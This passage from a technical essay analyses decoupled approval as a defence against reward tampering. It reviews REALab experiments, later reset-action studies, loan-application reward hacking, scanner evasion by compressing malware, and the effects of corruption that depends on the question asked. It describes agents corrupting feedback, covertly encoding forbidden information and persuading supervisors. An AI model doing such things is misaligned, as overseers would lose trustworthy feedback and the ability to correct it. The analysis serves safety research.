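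The agent also learned to tamper later in training than it did without a detector, so designers who stopped early might have concluded that the penalty had worked. Uesato and colleagues point out that designers can instead use a detector to help decide whether to deploy a system, and in this case they would easily have seen that something was wrong. The problem would be harder to notice if the detector caught the agent's early tampering but missed its later tampering, because the training would appear to have succeeded.

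### Seek-Avoid, where the approver did the work

In the second 3D task, *Seek-Avoid*, the agent must gather objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. For this task, Uesato and colleagues changed the approver by penalizing tampering while training its Q-network. They detected tampering by comparing true and observed rewards directly, which is possible only in a simulation. The resulting approver disapproved of tampering and lacked the kind of blind spot that had caused the learned detector to fail.

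| Method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 68% | 1.6 |
| Non-embedded | 1% | 14.1 |
| Coupled Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| Coupled policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |

Decoupling made no visible difference to tampering here, because coupled approval had already reduced it to 1%. DA-QL's 3% is within the variation between seeds, and so is the difference in return between the policy-gradient agents, which favors the coupled agent. Only the Q-learning agents differ clearly in return, by 3.4 points, but coupled Q-learning on Seek-Avoid is also the only case where Uesato and colleagues report returns varying by more than 1 point between runs.

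The researchers changed the approver because, with a tampering-agnostic one, tampering was frequent on Seek-Avoid, both in the approver's own behavior and in the agents that learned from it. This is consistent with the proof for DA-PG, since a decoupled agent still learns whatever its approver favors, including actions that happen to disturb the registers.

Seek-Avoid therefore shows that a good enough approver can make decoupling unnecessary in an easy case. Uesato and colleagues note, however, that the penalty may simply have made tampering harder for the coupled agents to discover.

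### A thousand random problems

In the 3D tasks, it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the feedback or from the difficulty of training a deep network. Uesato and colleagues therefore also tested the policy-gradient methods on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems. Each had 10 states and 4 actions, with random rewards and random probabilities of moving between states. They gave the states random offsets and scaled these up until the corruption was larger than the rewards. The approver was a Q-learning agent trained on the uncorrupted problem.

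An agent succeeded if its true return was more than 80% of the approver's. DA-PG succeeded on all 1,000 problems, and coupled policy gradient succeeded on 35%. On average, the coupled agent received more observed approval than DA-PG but less true approval, so it had successfully optimized incorrect feedback.

The coupled agent could reach 35% with no protection because the offsets are random, so some problems will offer little gain from corruption, or will offer it in the same places as the rewards. The criterion also allows a loss of up to 20%.

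This is the paper's clearest result and its least surprising, because the corruption satisfied the theorem's assumption exactly, by construction. Beyond the theorem, the experiment shows that DA-PG's noisy updates did not prevent it from learning across many different problems.

### How demanding is REALab?

The registers in REALab allow only limited kinds of corruption. According to *REALab*, an agent can shift all later feedback by a constant or change the feedback at the current step, but it cannot, for example, permanently raise the feedback for only certain observations or actions. Decoupled approval can cope with a constant shift, so the 3D experiments mostly test the method against the kind of tampering it was designed for.

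Uesato and colleagues suspect that REALab violates the assumption of additive query-independent corruption to some extent, and that their method worked anyway. The physical blocks could cause such violations. The last answer determines where the offset block stands, so it may also determine whether the agent bumps into it. If the agent is holding the offset block, the reading may depend on where the agent is standing and not on the answer. These examples are guesses about the physics, but if they are right, DA-PG's low tampering rate is slightly more encouraging than the theorem alone would suggest.

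Kumar and colleagues also adjusted how easy it was to tamper by tuning the distance between the registers and the apples. They had to do this because an agent can solve the REALab tasks without finding the registers, and in several experiments agents did not discover registers that were too far from the apples. The tuning was reasonable, since an agent that never discovers tampering cannot show whether it has an incentive to tamper. But it means the 78% for Standard RL and the 18% for coupled policy gradient hold for particular layouts. If the registers had been farther from the apples, the coupled agents would probably have tampered less, leaving less for decoupling to prevent.

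In many real applications, agents would find opportunities to tamper more easily. A personal assistant has to predict how its user will react to be useful, and the same predictions would help it influence the user's ratings. It would also come across ways to influence the user in its normal work, for example by recommending political articles. *REALab* names this difference as a limitation and suggests tasks in which the agent has to move registers to do its job. Its agents also cannot modify their own code or network activations.

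Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "unit test", the software engineering term for a small test of one component. They argue that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than in the real world, so a method that fails in REALab should not be trusted elsewhere, but that passing does not guarantee a method will avoid tampering elsewhere. Coupled approval and the tampering detector failed on Unlock Door. DA-PG passed, and DA-QL passed with some reservations.

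### Later experiments with tampering

No replication of the decoupled approval experiments appears to have been published. Outsiders could not easily have repeated them, because DeepMind built REALab on one of its internal simulators. But later work has given deep reinforcement learning agents other ways to tamper, and one series of experiments had a different result from Unlock Door.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received a reward for reaching the goal and a bonus for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time: to see something new, to grasp an object and to open a door. In some runs, the agent also had an action that reset all its needs to zero, which gave it the whole available bonus at once.

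The bonus could total at most 0.75 points per episode, less than an agent could earn by solving the task. On 200 sampled layouts, the best solutions that Metoyer checked used the reset once or twice, still reached the goal, and earned at least 1.46 points. An agent that maximized its reward would therefore have solved the task even with the reset available. Yet the PPO agents solved it in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it.

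These agents' policies stayed close to random to the end of training, whereas the Standard RL agents in REALab settled on tampering. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper. With the reset action available, having the bonus was worse than having none. In one setup, agents without the bonus solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the bonus and the reset action solved it in 1 of 20.

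A large enough penalty for using the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, the agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in all 20. This worked even though REALab's tampering detector failed, because the environment penalized every reset, while a learned detector penalizes only the tampering it recognizes.

In a second paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a computer search to choose the bonus. The search tried 120 candidates and kept one that helped agents learn two tasks. The reset action was not available during the search. When Metoyer later made it available, with no penalty for using it, the average success rate over the whole of training fell from 0.829 to 0.136 on one of those tasks, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The search had selected for usefulness in an environment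 without the exploit, so it could not reject a bonus that would fail once the exploit was available.

Neither paper tests decoupled approval. The agents learned from rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, and nobody judged actions they had not taken. The reset also changes what the reward function reads, instead of adding a fixed amount to its output. Unlike the Unlock Door results, the two papers show that the opportunity to tamper can keep an agent from learning, even when tampering is not the best policy and the agent never adopts it consistently.

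Counts of tampering can also be misleading. In the first paper, all 80 runs with a free reset qualified as heavy tampering because the agents used the reset more than 5 times per episode. But an agent acting at random would use it about 91 times in a full-length episode, so the label mostly reflected episode length.

A milder form of this problem may affect the Unlock Door figures. An episode of that task counts as tampering after a single large corruption, and it can end early if the agent takes the large apple. An agent that takes longer to reach the apple has more time to knock over a register by accident. DA-QL collected fewer points than DA-PG and may well have been slower, so some of the 12% of its episodes that counted as tampering could have been accidents.

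## Who can judge an action that was never taken?

In REALab, a neural network answered every query. A real designer would need a person or a model to do that job, and the theorems make the strong assumption that the answers are accurate. Suppose the personal assistant answers the mail but asks for feedback on postponing a meeting, which it didn't do. To score the postponement, the supervisor has to consider the situation before the mail went out, imagine the meeting moved, and estimate how the following weeks would have gone. The score also has to be comparable with the scores of every other action the assistant could have asked about.

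Under coupled approval, the supervisor can see what the action did. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling may make approval harder to give, because the supervisor has to predict the effects of an action that was never taken.

If the supervisor's score is off by $e(s,k)$, the expected DA-PG update follows $\delta(s,k) + e(s,k)$. An error that is the same for every action in a state drops out, just as the offset does, so a supervisor who overrates every action equally does no harm. Random errors average out, though this takes more judgments. An error that favors particular actions carries through to the expected update in full. In the mail example, with true scores of 8 and 2, the supervisor would have to overrate tampering relative to mail by more than 6 points before training favored tampering.

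### An outcome belongs to the taken action

Much of reinforcement learning relies on outcomes, such as a game score, a passed test or a sale, which take little effort to measure and no foresight to judge. But a query action usually has no outcome, because the agent took a different action.

Designers might try crediting the query action with the reward $r$ that followed the taken action. Given the state, that reward is independent of the query, so the expected update is

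$$\mathbb E[r]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

The cancellation that removes the corruption removes the sale as well.

They might instead keep only the steps where the two sampled actions are the same, so that the observed outcome comes from the action being judged. But approval on those steps would be coupled again. In the two-action example, the remaining feedback would be 10 for tampering and 1 for the intended action.

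### Trying the action somewhere else

Designers could run the query action in a simulator or a resettable copy of the environment to see its outcome. Whether this is safe depends on how they read the result.

Suppose someone copies the assistant's whole environment, including the score button, runs the query action in the copy, and uses the score reported there. Tampering usually presses the copied button, so it averages 11 while answering the mail averages 9, as under coupled approval. The real button then adds the same amount to both averages. Decoupling cancels that addition but can't cancel the corruption from the copied button, because that corruption depends on the query action.

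Designers can avoid this by measuring the outcome in the copy from outside, where the copied agent has no influence. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers could then just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator. The agent would still have no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks, but it could exploit everything else.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this with a language model that processes loan applications. The model first rewrites an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten text. In their synthetic data, the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could earn more reward by encoding nationality in the rewritten text. It did not learn to do this when another language model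 rated the rewriting, but it did when approval was based on scoring a frozen model's decision from the rewritten text. The rewrites described the finances of applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

They call this way of building approval "conceptually related to decoupled approval". The resemblance is limited, since the approver in REALab predicted an action's value without running the action to see its outcome, and the loan experiment involved no broken feedback channel. Still, the experiment shows that approval based on outcomes can bring back reward hacking even when the agent is myopic.

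Judgments made without seeing outcomes are often less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show human raters a simulated outcome before they rate an answer, so that they are less easily flattered. But Farquhar and colleagues argue that for very capable future systems it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with flattery by other means.

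They also rank ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe, by how much the score depends on what the agent achieves. The first four entries below come from that ranking, and the two value models are additions.

| Source of the score | How undesired behavior can return |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own prediction | The supervisor overrates an action's usefulness |
| A prediction market or research team | Forecasters take a hack into account without reporting it |
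| A simulation in which the supervisor finishes the task | The agent's action nudges the supervisor into completing a hack |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | The agent uses any hack that the simulator reproduces |
| A value model trained on secure rewards | The model errs in unfamiliar states, or the rewards were badly chosen |
| A value model trained on rewards the agent could corrupt | The model learns that tampering is valuable |

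The loan task also shows the problem with markets. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the price. The supervisor would then approve of the hack without knowing it existed.

Human supervisors can have the same problem as the last value model. A supervisor who approves of an action because similar ones went well before is relying on a record of past outcomes. If earlier tampering inflated that record, even the supervisor's honest opinion will corrupt the new scores in favor of particular actions.

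### An approver that knew the answer

Uesato and colleagues trained their approver on the true rewards, through a channel that no agent could tamper with. A designer who had such a channel for the real task would have little need for decoupled approval. The experiments therefore show what an agent learns from good approval, but not how a designer could obtain it.

Heath's learned approver for Camera Dropbox is somewhat closer to practical use, but to train it, someone still had to know which behavior was intended and which was hacking. Heath concludes that the main engineering problem is now to build approvers that have enough foresight but don't make reward hacking possible again.

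The approver's foresight does not have to be perfect. Farquhar and colleagues started with a perfect approver in Camera Dropbox and added increasing amounts of random noise. Better foresight made the myopic agent behave as intended more consistently, but even with a lot of noise they could find a planning horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. This is encouraging, but noisier approval required a longer horizon, which restores some of the incentive to hack that myopia removes. Random noise also averages out, whereas a person's misjudgments are likely to favor some actions over others.

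A subtler flaw in REALab's approver was that it approximated $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of an action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. A policy $\pi$ still in training needs feedback based on $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the value of the action if the agent keeps following $\pi$.

Suppose the assistant sometimes closes a document without saving it. The best policy would detect the mistake and recover the document at once, so under $Q^*$ the mistake lowers the expected return by 0.1 points. The current policy rarely detects it, so under $Q^\pi$ the mistake lowers the expected return by 5 points. The expected update is proportional to this drop, so an approver that uses $Q^*$ makes the correction fifty times too small.

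All agents make some errors, and Uesato and colleagues want training to focus on the most serious ones. Plain imitation treats every departure from the demonstrator alike. Approval is better suited to this goal because a supervisor can give actions nearly equal scores when the choice between them hardly matters. But to emphasize the right errors, supervisors would have to adjust their scores to the agent's current abilities. Uesato and colleagues suspect that people would find this unnatural, and they leave the question of how much it matters to future work.

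Farquhar and colleagues cite some evidence from earlier studies that people often consider an action's future consequences when they give feedback. These studies also found that human feedback can be modeled, like REALab's approval, as a comparison with the average action.

### Does the supervisor have to recognize tampering?

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, argued in the Alignment Newsletter that decoupled approval demands less of the supervisor than it may seem to. In his version of the personal assistant example, the user's ratings go into a file, which the assistant could rewrite to show maximum satisfaction. When the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the supervisor only has to notice that this would not help it be a good assistant, and does not also have to notice that it would corrupt the feedback. Shah calls this a pretty weak assumption, because the supervisor must avoid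 rewarding tampering but does not have to penalize it.

This argument is convincing when tampering is a separate action that does nothing for the task, but it is harder to apply when tampering is part of a useful action.

Suppose the assistant can tidy the user's documents with either of two scripts, and one of them also rewrites the satisfaction file, which adds 10 points. The supervisor reads both scripts, overlooks the extra lines, and scores each at 8. Under coupled approval, the tampering script receives 18 and the clean one 8, so training reinforces the hidden tampering. Under decoupled approval, both receive the same average offset, so the hidden lines give the tampering script no advantage.

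The tampering script has no disadvantage either. Training that rewards tidying strengthens both scripts, so an agent that starts out favoring the tampering script will probably keep using it. And if the supervisor mistakenly rates that script as even slightly more useful, say 8.5 against 8 because it prints a nicer summary, training will favor it even without the corruption.

Shah's condition should therefore be read as requiring only that the supervisor not rate an action that includes tampering above the best honest alternative. The supervisor need not recognize the tampering, so the condition is much easier to meet than detecting every form of it. The condition is hardest to meet when the agent has learned to make its proposals look good, and the theorem does not cover queries that persuade the supervisor.

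Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent trained to earn money discovers that it can send out malicious software. A scanner checks its outgoing code, and under ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A supervisor who scores proposals in advance has no reason to rate the compressed version higher, even if they have never thought about compression, so the agent gets no credit for evading the scanner unless evasion also looks useful.

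Useful-looking tampering may already have occurred on Seek-Avoid, where agents tampered often until Uesato and colleagues changed the approver.

### How accurate is foresight?

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence for research projects. It compared expert ratings of 43 research ideas before and after somebody carried them out. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and a language model wrote the other 24. Researchers spent about 100 hours on each project, and reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the idea came from.

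| Source of the idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Experts judged the human ideas almost exactly right on average but overrated the model's ideas by nearly 2 points out of 10. If their ratings had been used as approval scores, the model's ideas would have scored 1.2 points higher than the human ones, but once the projects were carried out, the human ideas scored 0.7 points higher. That 0.7-point lead is not statistically significant with so few projects, but the larger drop in scores for the model's ideas is. Decoupling doesn't remove this kind of error, and the overrated proposals were written by a machine, as an agent's queries would be. However, a three-month research project is a very large action, and smaller ones should be easier to judge.

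Models have not been reliable judges of proposed code changes either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 a hundred programming tasks, then had each model estimate whether a proposed solution was correct. The reviewing model could read the changed code but not run it, so the setup is fairly close to approval. On average, the models expected success in 73%, 77% and 61% of cases, while the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

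This overconfidence matters less for decoupled approval than it appears to, because a supervisor who overrates everything equally does no harm. The bigger problem is that the models could barely tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given one of each at random, a model had a 51% to 58% chance of rating the correct one higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about 11 percentage points on correct solutions and 12 on incorrect ones. That improved its calibration, but a uniform shift would make no difference to a decoupled agent. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on correct solutions and 16 on incorrect ones. The larger drop on incorrect solutions would help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

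These comparisons were between solutions to different tasks, whereas approval requires comparing actions in the same situation. Comparing actions could be easier because the task is equally difficult for both, or harder because the actions may look very similar. Newer models have also replaced all three.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge of individual steps by agents that operate a computer. Scores measure agreement with human labels, where 100 is perfect and rare answers count as much as common ones. With maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 97.0 at identifying each step's subgoal, close to the human score of 98.4. It scored 74.7 at judging whether the step made progress, compared with 94.1 for people, and 61.9 at judging whether the step was feasible, compared with 91.6.

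Progress is the closest of these to approval, and it isn't always well defined. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, judges can reasonably disagree about whether it is progress. These steps also came from an agent's actual run, and judging alternatives that the agent never took should be at least as difficult.

Collecting judgments without hindsight is at least practical. In *Counsel* (2026), a model judge sees what the agent saw before a step and what the agent then produced, but nothing that happened afterwards. Decoupled approval would need to judge steps that the agent only considered in the same way.

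Even a careful supervisor can only approve of actions whose benefits they can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. A supervisor would probably have given it low approval, and a myopic agent trained on those scores would have learned not to play it.

### The cost of asking

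People can train agents by approval. Uesato and colleagues credit the first practical demonstrations to TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2008) and COACH (Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2015). TAMER's trainers score the agent's behavior, while COACH's trainers give corrective advice. Versions with deep networks followed. Deep TAMER, from 2018, and a related system from 2019 learned the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

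At one judgment per second, 15 minutes comes to 900 judgments, compared with roughly 100 million steps for the agents in REALab. The network needed fewer judgments partly because it was also trained to reconstruct its own observations, which let it learn what its world looked like without using the trainer's time.

These results support approval more than decoupling, because the trainers reacted to what they had just watched the agent do, and nobody had corrupted their feedback. In the two-action example, an agent needed about 880 judgments under corruption just to detect the direction of the average update, so 15 minutes might not be enough.

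Model judges are faster than people, but they still cost money. Kaddour and colleagues report that an ordinary review of a code change cost $0.23 and one that looked for bugs cost $0.52. At those prices, 100 million judgments would cost $23 million or $52 million. But an agent would need far fewer judgments if each of its actions were a whole code change.

Designers can reduce the number of questions by asking at only some steps, provided that the agent's tampering does not affect which steps they choose. They can also make each action larger, such as "go to the kitchen". This makes the questions fewer and more natural, but leaves more room for tampering within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm. They expect this could be a severe constraint for very capable systems.

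Uesato and colleagues mention two ways to help the supervisor. In *amplification*, the agent in training helps the supervisor evaluate. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who only has to decide which made the better case. Either could make the scores more accurate, but both let AI systems influence the judgment of a particular query. If an assisting agent argues for its own proposals, its influence will differ from one query to the next, and decoupling will not cancel it.

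## What happens when the corruption depends on the question asked?

Uesato and colleagues themselves think that additive query-independent corruption is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Farquhar and colleagues also describe decoupled approval as similar to MONA but with stronger assumptions. Real feedback mechanisms rarely shift every answer by the same amount. *REALab* describes an assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen. The change is mostly unrelated to feedback, but if it makes parts of the satisfaction survey harder to notice, it affects the answers to some questions and not others. Similarly, a supervisor who reads inaccurate news may approve of particular actions that they would otherwise reject.

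How badly such corruption harms decoupled approval depends on which questions it favors and how often the agent causes it.

### The average answer to each question

Let $b(a,k)$ be the average amount by which corruption changes the answer about action $k$ when the agent has executed action $a$. Under decoupled approval, the executed action comes from the policy regardless of the question, so the average answer about $k$ in state $s$ is

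$$\delta(s,k) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(a,k)$$

The *observed advantage* of one query $k$ over another query $k'$ is the difference between their average answers:

$$\delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k') + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[b(a,k) - b(a,k')\big]$$

This is the true difference in approval plus a corruption term, which is the average difference in corruption with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. If the corruption is the same for every query, the corruption term is zero and only the true difference remains. Under coupled approval, the agent always asks about the action it executed, so the corruption term is $b(k,k) - b(k',k')$ and doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities.

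In the two-action example, the intended action has an approval of 1, tampering has an approval of 0, and the agent tampers with probability $p$. The expected DA-PG update to the logit for tampering is $-p(1-p)$ times the observed advantage of the intended action. Training therefore discourages tampering, on average, exactly when that advantage is positive. The table gives the advantage for five kinds of corruption. These figures and the other calculations in this section are not from the paper, but they follow from the formula.

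| Corruption | Decoupled approval | At $p = 0.05$ | At $p = 0.5$ | Coupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering adds 10 to every answer | $1$ | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Tampering replaces every answer with 10 | $1-p$ | 0.95 | 0.5 | −9 |
| Tampering reverses the sign of every answer | $1-2p$ | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Tampering adds 10 to answers about tampering only | $1-10p$ | 0.5 | −4 | −9 |
| Asking about tampering adds 10, whatever the agent executes | $-9$ | −9 | −9 | −9 |

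### Shifted, stuck and reversed scales

Suppose the personal assistant can edit the form its user fills in to give ratings. If it changes the scale from 1–10 to 11–20, every answer rises by 10, which is the case the theorems cover.

If tampering breaks the form so that every rating arrives as a 10, the answers on those steps contain no information. Uesato and colleagues use a permanent version of this overwriting to illustrate why learning is impossible under arbitrary corruption. In the two-action example, the answers are overwritten only on steps where the agent tampers, so it still learns from the other steps. The advantage shrinks to $1-p$ but never becomes negative. An agent that tampers 90% of the time gets a signal one tenth as strong, and needs about a hundred times as many judgments to detect it at the same noise level.

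Coupled approval can do better or worse than decoupled approval here, depending on the value at which the feedback gets stuck. Under coupled approval, the house robot whose sensor reads the maximum in the shower would learn to shower. If water made the sensor read 0 instead, the advantage under coupled approval would be 1, and the robot would learn faster to stay dry than under decoupled approval.

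The assistant could also relabel the form so that 1 means excellent and 10 means terrible. Decoupled approval then works as long as it tampers less than half the time. Above that, most answers arrive reversed and training reinforces tampering. Coupled approval appears safe in the table only because the true score of tampering is 0, which reversal leaves unchanged. If the supervisor recognizes tampering and scores it at $-P$, the reversed score is $+P$. Coupled training then reinforces tampering whenever $P$ exceeds 1, and more strongly as $P$ grows. Under decoupled approval, the advantage becomes $(1+P)(1-2p)$, so a penalty strengthens the signal but leaves the threshold at one half.

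Shifting, overwriting and reversing are all cases in which executing action $a$ multiplies every answer by $m_a$ and then adds some offset. Under decoupled approval, the observed advantage is then the true advantage times the average multiplier, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, m_a$. The multiplier for tampering is 1 when it shifts the scale, 0 when it overwrites the answers and −1 when it reverses them. Stretching the scale preserves the ranking because the multiplier is positive.

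Even a nonlinear distortion cannot give a worse action a higher average answer than a better one if it depends only on the true score and never puts a lower score above a higher one. This covers a considerably wider class than additive corruption, but the expected update no longer equals the uncorrupted one.

### Actions that promote themselves

Decoupling is less robust when the corruption raises feedback for a particular query. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if taking it can increase the observed feedback specifically for queries about that action.

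One of *REALab*'s examples of tampering is an assistant that persuades its users that the services it can easily automate are the most important. Suppose the assistant tidies the user's calendar and, in the same action, explains how much a tidy calendar matters. Executing this action may raise the user's rating of it without raising the rating of other actions, such as answering the mail.

If this adds 10 points in the two-action example, the observed advantage of the intended action is $1-10p$. Training therefore discourages tampering when $p$ is below 0.1 and reinforces it when $p$ is above 0.1. Each change in $p$ strengthens the trend, because a lower $p$ makes the answers more accurate and a higher $p$ inflates the score for tampering. The same algorithm, supervisor and corruption can thus lead to opposite policies depending on the initial value of $p$. Coupled approval has no safe region,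 because the supervisor is asked about tampering only when the agent has just tampered.

For a true advantage of $g$ and a self-promoting bonus of $B$, the threshold is $g/B$, so decoupled approval loses its robustness to scale. A bonus of 100 points lowers the threshold from 10% to 1%. If the intended action is only 0.1 points better, a bonus of 10 also lowers the threshold to 1%. This is a serious problem for agents that choose between single motor commands, since approvals for these commands often differ by very little.

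This kind of corruption does less harm in the mail example, where the true scores are 8 for answering the mail and 2 for tampering. The button is down after 90% of tampering attempts and 10% of attempts to answer the mail. If it raised only the scores for tampering, tampering would average $3+8p$ under decoupled approval, where $p$ is the probability that the agent tampers, and answering the mail would average 8. Training would therefore favor the mail as long as the agent tampered less than 62.5% of the time. Under coupled approval, tampering would average 11, so training would favor it from the start.

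Penalties for recognized tampering also raise the threshold. With a penalty of $P$, the advantage in the two-action example is $1+P-10p$, so a penalty of 4 moves the threshold from 10% to 50%. The same penalty would not be enough under coupled approval. A supervisor who only partly recognizes tampering can therefore protect a decoupled agent that does not tamper too often.

Whether training reinforces a way of tampering depends on the total probability of all the actions that raise its score. Suppose an agent has twenty ways to tamper, takes each 4% of the time, and each raises only its own score. The agent tampers on 80% of steps, but each way of tampering is below its threshold, so training discourages all twenty. If each instead raises the scores of all twenty, those scores are 8 points too high on average and training reinforces them all. Small variations on a single trick would probably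 behave like the second case, because a user won over by one version of a message is likely to rate the other versions more highly too.

The effect changes again when one action promotes another. Suppose the assistant praises calendar tidying in a separate message. Scores for tidying then rise in proportion to how often the assistant sends the message, but scores for sending the message do not. If the supervisor sees no use in the message, training makes the assistant send it less often, and the inflation in the tidying scores fades. If the user's enthusiasm lasted only one step, coupled approval would avoid even this temporary error, because the assistant would never request feedback on tidying in a step when it sent the message.

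### Questions that persuade the supervisor

In the last row of the table, the question itself corrupts the feedback. The agent proposes an action in a way that makes it look better than it is, and the supervisor overrates it by 10 points. The action the agent executes doesn't affect this error, so the observed advantage is −9 for every $p$, as it is under coupled approval. Even if the agent makes this proposal only once in a thousand steps, the proposal's probability rises on average, though slowly.

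Human-in-the-loop approval would fail in the same way. It protects the score by collecting it before the action takes effect, but a persuasive proposal affects the supervisor as soon as they read it. To the learning algorithm, persuasion is a supervisor's error that favors certain actions. It is worse than an ordinary error because the agent can search for it. Any wording that happens to earn a higher score becomes more probable, whether or not the action has improved.

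Myopic optimization does not remove this incentive either, because the agent can persuade the supervisor within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues discuss letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the supervisor scores it, and warn that such explanations can make reward hacking within a single step more likely.

Designers therefore have to inform the supervisor without giving the agent too much influence. A supervisor judging an action that was never taken needs to know what the action would do, and the agent is often the easiest source of that information. But the more the agent can write in a query, the more chances it has to mislead. A motor command chosen from a short list leaves almost no room for persuasion, while a page of argument for a business plan leaves a great deal. Designers could have someone else describe the proposed action, or show the supervisor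 only its exact content, such as the code that would run. Neither measure helps if the content is itself misleading, as with the assistant's script whose extra lines the supervisor overlooked.

### Is it enough that tampering is rare?

Uesato and colleagues suggest that much weaker assumptions might be enough. They conjecture that the expected updates would still be aligned with high probability if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to select a self-aggrandizing action at each step. They suspect this may be why decoupled approval worked in REALab, but they leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

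The two-action example supports part of this conjecture. In that example, "sufficiently unlikely" means a probability below $g/B$, and an agent below this threshold moves further below it on average. But the conjecture requires tampering to stay rare at *every* step, and whether it does depends on training.

Whether the agent learns to tamper depends most on its starting policy. DA-PG starts with all parameters at zero, so a policy with one logit per action initially chooses every action equally often. With two actions, one of which tampers, the agent starts at a tampering probability of $p = 0.5$, above the threshold of 0.1, and learns to tamper. With one tampering action among twenty, it starts at $p = 0.05$ and learns to avoid tampering, at least on average.

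An agent can also cross the threshold by chance. With a step size of 0.5, a single step on which the agent both tampers and asks about tampering can raise the probability of tampering from 5% to 86%. The same jump can happen under additive corruption, but later updates then push the probability back down. With a self-aggrandizing action, the agent is now above the threshold, so later updates push the probability further up. Tampering becomes rarer as training goes on, so this coincidence would occur in only about one run in ten. With a step size of 0.05, it raises the probability only from 5% to 7.8%, and the agent would need at least two such coincidences close together to cross the threshold. A baseline reduces the noise but cannot move the threshold, because it subtracts the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

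DA-QL is vulnerable at the start for a different reason. On its first visit to a state, it draws both actions uniformly at random. With two actions, there is a one in four chance that both draws are tampering. If they are, and $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.1$, the learning rate for the resulting answer is 0.2, so the Q-value for tampering jumps from 0 to 2. The intended action never earns more than 1, so the agent then favors tampering. It tampers on 75% of second visits, which brings the average answer about tampering to 7.5 and keeps tampering favored. The importance-sampling correction does not help, because it makes the Q-values approach the average answers at equal rates, and here the average answers are wrong.

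If DA-QL gets through its early visits without this happening, its separate exploration rates protect it, because the threshold depends on how often the agent *executes* tampering, not on how often it asks about it. By the hundredth visit, an agent that favors the intended action tampers only 0.5% of the time, so a self-aggrandizing bonus of 10 inflates the answers by an average of 0.05 points. Designers could make more deliberate use of this separation by restricting what the agent executes early in training while letting it ask about anything.

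In one run of Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of a monitor's penalty for mentioning an applicant's nationality, so training rewarded such mentions. The model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, still did not mention nationality and continued to encode it covertly. The researchers think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training, so it hardly explored doing so. The experiment did not involve decoupling or a corrupted channel, but it shows that a badly wrong signal can have little effect on behavior that an agent almost never tries.

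### When the two draws are not quite independent

The other condition, that the taken and query actions are independent, may also hold only approximately. Suppose the query action copies the taken action on a share $\rho$ of steps, perhaps because a programming error reuses a random number. Tampering then precedes a larger share of the answers about tampering than of the answers about the intended action, and the difference between these shares is $\rho$. If tampering adds 10 to every answer, the observed advantage of the intended action falls from 1 to $1-10\rho$.

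Even the otherwise harmless kind of corruption thus becomes harmful once more than 10% of the queries are copies. This threshold does not depend on $p$, unlike the one for self-aggrandizing actions, so making tampering rare does not help. The two problems also compound. If 5% of queries are copies, the threshold for a self-aggrandizing action with a bonus of 10 falls from 10% to about 5.3%.

Even without a programming error, a supervisor can create this dependence by skipping some questions about actions the agent didn't take, which are harder to answer. Suppose the agent tampers half the time, and the supervisor answers every question that matches what the agent did but only half of the others. Two thirds of the answers about tampering then follow an act of tampering, compared with one third of the answers about the intended action. With an offset of 10, the average approval is 6.7 for tampering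 and 4.3 for the intended action, so training reinforces tampering. The agent drew its actions independently, but the supervisor's choice of which questions to answer made them dependent in the training data. A supervisor can avoid this by deciding whether to answer without knowing what the agent did.

### What REALab's registers can and cannot do

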